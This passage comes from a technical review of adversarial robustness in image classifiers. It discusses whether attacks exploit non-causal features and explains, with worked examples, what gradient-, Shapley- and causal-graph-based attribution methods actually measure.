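Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They used sparse autoencoders too, but measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

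Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models that had reference values, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with them.

In small networks trained to distinguish two classes of digits or clothing, adversarial training raised F up to twofold. With ten classes, F often fell, by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with eight units lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

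These results contradict the simple prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They may not conflict with Gorton and Lewis's result, because their classifiers had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks lower F. F is also an imperfect measure, because it rises when a network uses its features more evenly, even if their directions overlap no more than before. It also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

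### Width and depth

Another objection to the superposition account concerns the shape of networks. A narrow layer must carry more information per neuron than a wide layer carrying the same total. Critics infer that, if the account is right, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. They cite *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) as having found the reverse. Similarly, *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that reducing the capacity of the last stage of a large residual network can make it more robust.

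One reply is that the account makes no such prediction. Two networks that learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons may have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. This depends on whether each layer must represent all the features or the network can divide them among its layers. The comparisons of networks with different shapes do not show which is the case.

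Both studies also used adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training changes how many features a network stores. In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, it barely changed F in a ResNet-18 with a quarter of the usual width but greatly increased it in one with double the usual width. Width is therefore a poor stand-in for superposition in these networks. As a more direct test, Bereska and colleagues suggest designing networks that limit superposition and then measuring their robustness.

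## Whether the features that attacks use are non-causal

Ordinary attacks often change predictive, non-robust features. For the claim about attacks to hold, those features must also be non-causal, but researchers often treat "non-robust" and "non-causal" as the same property. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), for example, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues credit Ilyas and colleagues with the view that networks exploit features that are "predictive but not causal", although Ilyas and colleagues did not test causation.

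A feature's robustness depends on how far a small perturbation can change it. Its causal status depends on where its correlation with the label comes from. Neither property implies the other, and every combination is possible:

| | Causal | Non-causal |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | An animal's shape | A grass background |
| Non-robust | Fine fur texture, or a tiny lesion | A scanner's noise pattern |

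An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 cannot turn a meadow into a beach. Grass can therefore be a robust feature for recognizing cows, even though it is non-causal, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. A lesion is a causal feature because the disease produces it, but the same attacker could erase one that is only a few pixels wide and slightly brighter than the tissue around it. Raising the perturbation limit can make robust features non-robust, but it doesn't change whether they are causal.

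Visibility to people is a third property, easily confused with the other two. People readily see grass, which is non-causal, and may overlook a faint lesion. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* describes robust features as more interpretable and expects a radiologist to see its perturbed images as unchanged but mislabelled. But even if a perturbation looks like noise, this is weak evidence that the features it changes are non-causal.

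### Features that only one kind of training can use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* argues that non-robust features are shortcuts. It compares them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training data to make a classifier give a chosen answer. Such a pattern helps only with classification, whereas a real feature should help a network however it is trained.

To test this, the researchers built two training sets using Ilyas and colleagues' method for their robustified set, which alters unrelated images to reproduce a network's internal response to the labelled ones. They built the robust set using an adversarially trained network with no limit on the size of the alterations, and the non-robust set using a standard network with each alteration limited to a length of 0.5.

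They then trained networks on each set in four ways. Supervised learning predicts labels. The other three methods do not use labels: contrastive learning teaches a network to respond alike to altered copies of one image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove noise. A simple linear classifier, fitted to each network's internal representation, then measured what the network had learned. The score for a set of features is

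relative usefulness = (accuracy after training on those features) / (accuracy after training on the original images)

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the lowest scores were 0.672 and 0.134, but the paper also lists 0.074 for non-robust features under contrastive learning, so the second figure should be lower. Supervised learning alone gave a smaller gap on Tiny-ImageNet, with 0.880 for robust features and 0.645 for non-robust ones.

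These results show that the usefulness of non-robust features depends heavily on the training method, but they do not show that the features are non-causal. In the non-robust set, the pattern that matches the label is a faint addition to an unrelated picture. A network that learns to fill in missing patches gains almost nothing from representing such a pattern, because it hardly affects the reconstruction error. The same would be true of real fur texture if it were equally faint. But a grass background fills much of the picture, so all four methods would probably learn it. The test may therefore favour prominent features over faint ones, whether or not they are causal.

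The difference between training methods also depends partly on how researchers construct the attacks. A CIFAR-10 classifier built on a contrastive network was 78.5% accurate on clean images and 70.3% accurate under an attack on the full contrastive loss, which includes random image alterations and an extra network layer. A simpler attack, which only pushed the network's representation of an image away from its original value, reduced accuracy to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly reduced it to 0.8%. The paper describes the distinction between training methods as "not absolute".

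### Non-robust features that mislead on clean photographs

If non-robust features were only accidental patterns in the data, they might sometimes mislead a model even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* looks for such cases in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, sorting them by whether a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one each classify them correctly.

| | Adversarially trained model correct | Adversarially trained model wrong |
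|---|---|---|
| Standard model correct | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Standard model wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

The paper uses the term "jammed set" for the 2,140 images that only the adversarially trained model gets right. It attributes the standard model's errors on these photographs to fine patterns that point to the wrong class. In the main comparison of six model pairs, such images made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the total.

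Blurring away the finest detail raised the standard model's accuracy on the jammed set from 0% to 31.8%. The same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both models had classified correctly. But some of the recovery comes from how the jammed set was selected. The standard model got every image in it wrong, so any alteration that changed its answers could only improve its score. Any two models that sometimes disagree would produce a jammed set, whether or not non-robust features caused the disagreement.

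Small crops had a similar effect. Cropping 2% of each image at the edges removed 738 images from the jammed set and added 873 new ones. The set also depended on the model. For two different architectures, usually less than 15% of the images in at least one of their jammed sets were in both. So the misleading patterns are not simply defects of particular photographs.

The paper's causal test combines the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse structure of an image that both models classify correctly. Only 0.17% of these hybrids received the jammed image's wrong label. Jammed images reassembled from their own components kept their wrong label 99.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that fine patterns mislead the model only when they line up with the structure of the image they came from.

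This intervention on the input can show what causes the model's output, but not whether the patterns are causally related to the label. Even as a test of the output, it is somewhat biased against the patterns. The coarse structure came from images that the standard model usually recognises without their fine detail, so a misleading pattern would have to overcome strong evidence for another class.

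A feature can mislead a model and still be causal. In the task with one strong input and a hundred weak ones, each weak input points to the wrong class about 38% of the time, whether it records fur or a camera. A dog with unusually cat-like fur would mislead a classifier that relied on fur, even though fur is a causal feature. In the table, cases where only the standard model succeeded are more than twice as common as cases where only it failed, so whatever extra features it used helped more than they hurt.

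### Fine patterns that belong to larger ones

Some non-robust features may be small parts of robust ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish non-robust features that respond to parts of a recognisable pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, from those that respond to unrelated artefacts of the dataset. They call the first kind entangled with robust features.

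They trained classifiers on adversarial perturbations with random or shifted target labels, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the classifiers on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the label. A classifier that had learned only unrelated artefacts should do no better than guessing on these images. With shifted targets, any robust features a classifier had learned would lower its accuracy further.

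The table gives the results for robustified images made with a network trained against perturbations of length up to 0.5. ImageNet-9 is a set of animal photographs sorted into nine groups.

| Training data | CIFAR-10: ordinary images | CIFAR-10: robustified images | ImageNet-9: ordinary images | ImageNet-9: robustified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 94.1% | 69.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
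| Perturbations, random targets | 46.8% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 28.6% |
| Perturbations, shifted targets | 21.9% | 14.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The shifted-target classifiers did better than chance on both datasets, which is hard to explain unless some of the non-robust features they learned also occur within robust patterns. The margin on CIFAR-10 is small, though, and Springer and colleagues claim this only of some non-robust features. In a related experiment, they found that targeted attacks made with networks trained to resist very small perturbations fooled standard networks of other architectures far more often than attacks made with a standard network. Slightly robust features thus seem to be more widely shared among networks.

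If the larger pattern is an animal's face, a fine pattern that belongs to it is probably causal too. But if the larger pattern is a lawn, the fine patterns could be blades of grass. These are entangled with a robust feature, so a classifier that learned them would pass the test even though they are not causal. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that all non-robust features are isolated artefacts, but it doesn't show whether they are causal.

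### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can make models rely more on spurious features, which makes them less robust when spurious correlations change. This is some evidence against the claim that attacks work mainly through non-causal features.

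They first analysed a linear model that predicts a number from "core" inputs, which determine the answer, and "spurious" inputs, which are only correlated with the core ones. For normally distributed data, the adversarial training loss is

loss = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε · ‖θ‖*)²

where σ is the typical size of the model's error on clean inputs, θ is its list of weights, c₁ = √(2/π) and c₂ = 1 − c₁². As in Goh's formula for linear features, ‖θ‖* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the weighted sum. Adversarial training thus accepts a larger error on clean inputs if that makes ‖θ‖* sufficiently smaller.

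Suppose a model has one core input and one spurious input that nearly always equals it. The model can give the core input a weight of 1, or give each input a weight of 0.5, with almost the same predictions. If the attacker's limit is on the length of the perturbation, ‖θ‖* is 1 with the first weighting and 0.71 with the second, because the attacker must divide the perturbation between two inputs. Adversarial training therefore favours using the spurious input.

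If the limit applies to each input separately, ‖θ‖* is 1 for both models, and splitting the weight has no advantage. But if the spurious input is measured on a scale three times as large, a weight of one third on that input alone gives nearly the same predictions and lowers ‖θ‖* to 0.33. The model that best resists attacks then ignores the core input. A background that differs greatly between classes is like this larger input.

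Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets on photographs. Ten had learned to resist perturbations of limited length and ten to resist a limited change per pixel. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from either photographs of the same class or randomly chosen photographs. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy was 9.7% lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones, and the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained against the longest perturbations was 18.9% lower.

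Nine of the ten length-limited models lost more percentage points of accuracy than the standard models, but only five of the ten pixel-limited models did. On Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds, all ten length-limited models and six of the pixel-limited models lost more. This difference between the two kinds of training fits the linear analysis.

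The models also did disproportionately badly on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints. Their accuracy on noisy and blurred images, which keep the link between object and background intact, was no worse than expected from their lower accuracy on clean images.

In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 by giving most images from five classes a slight red tint and most images from the other five a slight green one. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the classifier was under attack, provided the test images had the same tints.

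Backgrounds and tints are non-causal but fairly robust, so they belong in the upper right cell of the first table. The results refute any general claim that relying on non-causal features makes a model vulnerable, and show that removing non-robust features does not leave only causal ones. They do not establish whether the non-robust features are causal. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they studied may differ from those that attacks exploit.

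### Perturbations that affect people

People learn to recognise objects across many places and lighting conditions, so a pattern that affects their judgement is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset's cameras. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial perturbations affect human judgement. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and added a layer to each network that imitated the eye's lower resolution away from the centre of gaze.

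Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed each pixel by 32 of 256 brightness levels, a noticeable amount. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them. For all three pairs of classes, most people made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones (22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage).

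A perturbation might cause errors just by obscuring part of the picture. In another condition, both answers were wrong, so people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the class the attacker was aiming for more often than chance, and obscuring the picture would not by itself explain that. Without a time limit, people generally still recognised the original object.

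Veerabadran and colleagues found that smaller perturbations affected people's choices when they had unlimited time. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Because the pictures stayed the same when the question changed, a general preference for the clearer copy could not explain the results.

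With changes of only two brightness levels, people chose the copy that the attack predicted 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was very small, but it was reliable across almost 400 participants and grew with the size of the perturbation. Across images, the strength of people's preferences correlated only weakly with the strength of the network's, at 0.13 to 0.29 in three experiments.

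Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared sensitivity to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Participants responded more to perturbations made with self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, than to ones made with convolutional networks, which first process small neighbourhoods of pixels and then combine the results. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. Perturbations that alter an object's outline, even faintly, plausibly change causal features.

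These experiments show that some perturbations contain patterns that people also use. Both teams attacked several networks together, which selects for features the networks share, so a typical attack on one network may contain fewer of these patterns. People also use non-causal features, as when someone guesses that a blurred shape on a lake is a boat.

Studies of more visible alterations disagree about how similarly people and networks respond. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can anticipate the labels machines give to a wide range of such images, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell almost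 to chance.

The attacks that researchers commonly use to test robustness may change an object so visibly that the image's original label no longer fits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that images that fool the best networks often fool people too. Such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and some apparent errors by robust models may be reasonable responses to the changed object.

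Robustness does not guarantee that a model uses the features people use, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and Lapid (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially robust classifiers confidently disagreed. Four such classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance but less accurately than the majority judgement of other people did. The same was true of 17 other robust models not used to generate the images.

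### Artefacts that still predict

A non-robust feature could be a real pattern in the world, meaningless noise, or an artefact, which is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and the instrument or method used to observe it. Participants in the debate often consider only the first two. Artefacts can mislead people who misunderstand them, but they can still be useful for prediction.

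The Doppler effect is a familiar case. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself does not change. A listener who thinks it does is mistaken, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed. Another example comes from signal processing. When engineers approximate a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot still shows where the jump is, even though it gives the wrong height for the signal.

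Neural networks may produce similar artefacts as they transform an image, and some of these could predict the label. Whether to use them depends on the purpose and on knowing how they arise. Discarding every feature that people cannot perceive would be too cautious. Many birds can distinguish colours that look the same to people, and the patterns these colours form in plumage are real. Networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise rely on patterns that span a whole molecule and that no person could recognise.

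Some artefacts don't fit neatly into either column of the table. When a camera photographs finely striped fur, the stripes can interact with the sensor's grid to produce broad bands called moiré. The animal helps to cause the bands, but a camera with a different sensor may not record them. Like a car's shadow, they are an effect of the object that depends on the circumstances.

One proposed way to identify artefacts is triangulation, an approach from the social sciences in which researchers study the same question with several imperfect methods and trust a result that all of them produce. The comparison of four training methods is a test of this kind. Triangulation works best if the methods have different weaknesses, but researchers do not yet know which training choices produce which artefacts. It also cannot detect a non-causal feature that is present in the pictures, because every method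 trained on photographs of cows on grass has the same opportunity to learn about grass.

### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether a feature is causal, researchers have to change its suspected non-causal source while keeping the labelled object fixed. In the example of the photographer with two cameras, they could photograph the same cats and dogs with the cameras swapped, then use the new photos to test a classifier trained on a shifted-target set.

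If the classifier still recognises the animals after the cameras are swapped, the features it learned are tied to the animals. If it labels most cats as dogs and most dogs as cats, it was relying on the cameras. If its accuracy falls to about 50%, with errors unrelated to the camera, the new photographs may have lost the detail it needs. Using a third camera would be less informative, because a drop in accuracy could mean either that the classifier relied on the original cameras or that it needs finer detail than the new camera records.

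A real dataset would probably give a mixture of these results. The researchers could estimate the proportions by comparing how often the predictions follow the animal with how often they follow the camera. They should also do the reverse by photographing a dog where the cat had been, with the same camera and lighting. Only features of the animal should then change, not traces of the camera or the room.

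The experiment can rule out only the sources it varies. Assigning cameras, locations and lighting to animals at random would cover many sources at once, including some that nobody suspects, but would require new photographs. Starting with existing pictures would take less work. Moayeri and colleagues applied their background swaps to standard and adversarially trained models, and the same images could test classifiers trained only on perturbations. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that these classifiers rely on backgrounds. If the drop were small, sensor noise and image compression would remain possible sources, because pasting an object onto a new background does not remove the traces that the original camera left on the object.

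## What attribution methods compute and in which sense it is causal

Computing an attribution map requires only a trained model, an input and sometimes a sample of other inputs, whereas an experiment with swapped cameras requires new photographs. The map's scores alone can therefore only describe how inputs affect the model's output.

Different attribution methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

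### Gradients, baselines and layers

Let f(x) be a model's score for one class and xᵢ one of its inputs. The input gradient is

∂f/∂xᵢ

The partial derivative of the score with respect to xᵢ measures how fast the score would change if someone changed xᵢ very slightly and left the other inputs alone. PGD computes its steps from almost the same quantity, the gradient of the loss.

A gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the input would change the output. Suppose a model takes one input, x, and returns the smaller of x and 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero because a slight change to x leaves the output at 1, but lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

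Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the example, a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1, while a baseline of 1.5 gives it a score of 0. Both scores are correct because each is the change in output from its own baseline. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so a black cat's ears get a score of zero even if the model depends on them.

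Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of the pixels. Such a layer has many channels, and each channel k is a coarse grid of activity Aᵏ. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get a weight for each channel, then adds up the weighted grids:

wₖ = average over positions of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

map = ReLU( Σ wₖ Aᵏ )

The map marks where channels that raise the class score are active, so the causes it describes are activations inside the network. Enlarging its grid to the size of the image and reading it as a map of pixels assumes that each cell depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. In a deep network, a cell usually depends on a much larger area of the image.

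### Shapley values and missing inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they reveal the inputs one at a time, credit each input with the change in the expected output when it appears, and average over all possible orders. For n inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that do not contain i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the whole difference, but they can divide it differently. For f = x₁x₂², with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns one third of the difference to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, while Shapley values assign half to each.

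A model can't run with inputs missing, so v(S) requires a way to fill them in. One option is conditioning, which draws the missing inputs from cases that share the known values. The other is intervening, which sets the known inputs and draws the rest from the whole dataset regardless of those values:

conditioning: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

intervening: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference between conditioning and intervening with a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1. Conditioning on x₂ reveals x₁, so it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 if x₂ is added first and changes nothing if x₂ is added second. The same holds for x₁, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of 0.25, although the model never uses x₂. Intervening on x₂ doesn't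 change the distribution of x₁, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores 0.5.

They argue for intervening because an explanation of an algorithm should describe what its inputs do. Overwriting one input leaves the others as they were. In the notation of causal inference,

E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The formula requires no knowledge of causal relations outside the computer. The software package SHAP was based in theory on conditioning, but it used intervening as an approximation because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider intervening the correct method, and they warn against "improving" the package by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

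They also compared both versions on linear models, where they took the true contribution of an input to be its weight times its distance from its mean. The interventional version came closer, but this is weak evidence for their position because interventional Shapley values equal this quantity by definition in a linear model.

Intervening runs the model on input combinations such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which never occur in the data, so the scores may depend on how the model treats inputs unlike any it was trained on. Conditioning avoids such combinations but, as Sarpong and Commey note, requires estimates of how all the inputs depend on one another.

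### From the output to the label

All these scores can describe causes of the model's output. They describe causes of the label only if the inputs are not effects of the label, no unmeasured factor influences both an input and the label, and the model has learned the correct average label for every combination of inputs, including rare ones. Then, with the other inputs held fixed, changing one input to the model changes its output by as much as the same change in the world would change the average label.

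Medical data often violate the first assumption. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. A good model will use the behaviour to predict the condition, so changing the behaviour changes the prediction but doesn't cure the condition. Image classification also violates the assumption, since the animal causes the pixels.

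A faithful attribution map can still help under the broader definition of a causal feature, which also includes effects of the object. The map can show that the model uses the pixels of a cat's ears, but we need knowledge of cats to conclude that they have ears wherever and however someone photographs them.

### An input that only cancels noise

Some inputs affect the output without predicting the label at all. These are suppressors, like the light in the example of pale and dark animals. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a simple case that Haufe had introduced earlier. The label y is +1 or −1, and a disturbance d is independent of it:

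x₁ = y + d, x₂ = d

f = x₁ − x₂ = y

If d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right label about 63% of the time. The input x₂ alone is no better than guessing. Together, the two inputs give the label exactly, because subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the disturbance.

For y = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3. The table shows how several methods score them.

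| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values, intervening | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values, conditioning | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Covariance of each input with the output | 1 | 0 |

Neither way of filling in missing inputs gives x₂ a score of zero. If d is −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and integrated gradients scores them −2 and 3. x₁, the only input that carries information about the label, then appears to count against the correct answer, while the uninformative x₂ appears to support it.

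Wilming and colleagues also analysed inputs whose noise is only partly shared. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weight for x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight for x₁. With a correlation of 0.8 and a noise standard deviation three times as large in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor x₂ gets a weight 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the informative input x₁. Keeping only the inputs with the highest scores would therefore not remove suppressors. The methods that gave x₂ a score of zero, including the covariance in the last row, all use statistics of the data as well as the model.

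*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a high score for x₂ as an error because it defines an important feature as one that depends statistically on the label. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues make this a requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give an input a non-zero score only if that input, taken alone, is associated with the label. They argue that the common uses of attribution depend on this property. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease.

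However, the scores 4 and −3 correctly describe the model by the standard of Janzing and colleagues, because the model does subtract x₂. A score of zero for x₂ would hide an input that an attacker could use. When y = 1, raising x₂ by slightly more than 1 makes the output negative, even though x₂ is uncorrelated with the label.

Much of the disagreement comes from considering different interventions. Overwriting the number x₂ changes the output, but changing the disturbance alters both inputs equally and leaves the output unchanged, which is why Haufe and colleagues describe the model as invariant to x₂. The scores of 4 and −3 measure the effect of overwriting numbers, and readers go wrong when they take them as information about the disturbance or the label.

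The statistical association property is also too strict as a general rule. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) points out that judging inputs one at a time misses their interactions. Suppose two independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither input alone is associated with the label, so the property would require a score of zero for both, even though together they determine the label.

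Suppressors make it harder to find spurious features with attribution maps. A model may use a watermark on an X-ray only to cancel unwanted variation in other pixels, not as a sign of disease. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that such a watermark could still receive a high score, and that "correcting" the model might needlessly lower its accuracy. Attribution scores alone do not distinguish these two uses, so one has to check whether the watermark predicts the label in the data.

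*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same subtraction example to motivate a correction for non-linear models. Such corrections rely on statistical associations, so they can remove suppressors but cannot separate causal features from spurious ones. For example, they would not filter out a watermark that predicts disease because it shows which hospital the patient went to.

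### Adding a causal graph of the inputs

Martin and Haufe want scores that concern the label, and argue that data alone cannot provide them. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes, who make up 15% of the total. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But with noise of standard deviation 10, a reading of 129 means a 91% chance of diabetes if C was 35, 15% if it was 60 and 0.3% if it was 85. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes is no longer needed to explain it. Shapley values computed by conditioning therefore make carbohydrates look protective.

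Their remedy, cc-Shapley, intervenes on the other inputs while still observing the one under study:

E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

If someone sets the glucose value by hand, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, and carbohydrates score zero. Glucose keeps a positive score because it is an effect of the disease. Setting the value by hand removes the false association that comes from conditioning on a common effect. Other non-causal associations can remain. For example, a watermark that shares a common cause with the disease can still score above zero.

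Other methods use a causal graph to explain the model's output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) intervenes on a feature and lets the features it affects change in response, then separates the direct effect on the prediction from the indirect effect. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, bring the same idea to integrated gradients, which is much cheaper to compute for thousands of inputs. For each input with causes among the other inputs, they train a small model to predict its value from those causes. An input's score is then

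Rᵢ = ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂α) dα + Σⱼ ∫ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα

The first term is the direct effect of the part of xᵢ that its causes do not explain. The sum covers indirect effects through each input j that xᵢ influences. The scores still add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Suppose a model returns x₂, and x₂ equals 2x₁ plus noise. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, ordinary integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes all 3 points of the output to x₂ and none to x₁. The causal version attributes 2 points to x₁, for its influence on x₂, and the remaining 1 to x₂.

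If we add an arrow from x₂ to x₁ in the suppressor example, the same formula gives x₂ a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect of +3, for a total of 0, and gives x₁ a score of 1. But if x₂ is only a sensor's reading of the disturbance, changing that reading would not change x₁, so the arrow would be wrong. Without the arrow, the scores of x₁ and x₂ return to 4 and −3. We cannot tell from data on x₁ and x₂ which graph is right.

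### Comparison with known effects

Michiels and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 inputs and known causal relations. For each input, they calculated how changing it from the baseline to its actual value truly affected the model's output, then compared the ranking of these effects with each method's ranking. For inputs that no other input causes, the causal version's ranking correlated almost perfectly with the true one. Causal Shapley values did almost as well, while ordinary integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did much worse. Both causal methods used the true equations in the main test, but learning the equations from data with a known graph made little difference.

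The advantage is clearest for inputs at the start of a causal chain. In the example with x₂ = 2x₁ plus noise, the method scores x₁ above x₂, even though changing x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 2 on average and changing x₂ from 0 to 3 changes it by 3. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the method may give too little weight to inputs in the middle of a chain, although it still ranked best when they included all inputs.

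These known effects concern the model's output, not the label. A simulation of gene activity came closer to testing causes in the process that generated the data. Michiels and colleagues trained networks to predict how far simulated cells had developed, and checked whether the method ranked the genes driving that development highest. On a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking 100, it scored 97.8. They then damaged the part of the graph that contained those genes:

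| Share of arrows changed | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

False arrows did little harm, probably because the small models found no relation to learn for them. Wrong directions were much more damaging.

In real cells treated with interferon, the method ranked regulatory genes that respond to the treatment higher than ordinary integrated gradients did. Only an approximate graph was available for judging this result. The two methods suit different purposes, and this one was worse at finding genes whose activity changed. In one cell type, 64% of its top hundred genes had changed, compared with 90% for ordinary integrated gradients.

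The user of the method must know the causal graph of the inputs, meaning which inputs influence which others, and this graph must have no loops. Unmeasured common causes bias the scores. Biologists can take much of the graph from databases of gene regulation, but there is no such graph for the pixels of an image, because pixels do not cause one another. Their common causes are the objects, the light and the camera.

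Even with the right graph, the method can give a score to an input that the model never uses, as it did for x₁. Michiels and colleagues say the method isn't meant for debugging a model. A method without the graph is therefore better for someone who wants an explanation that is faithful in the sense used by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Describing the model alone is also difficult. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* considers the task of determining how the output responds when one input changes within a limited range around its current value. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and "linear", here meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

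The argument is easiest to follow with one input at x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Consider two models:

- Model A rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and continues to rise.
- Model B rises to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and to 0.9 at x = 1.1.

Both inputs score 1, but raising x slightly increases model A's output and decreases model B's. A model's behaviour between the baseline and the range of interest can always offset its behaviour within that range, so any score is compatible with any local behaviour.

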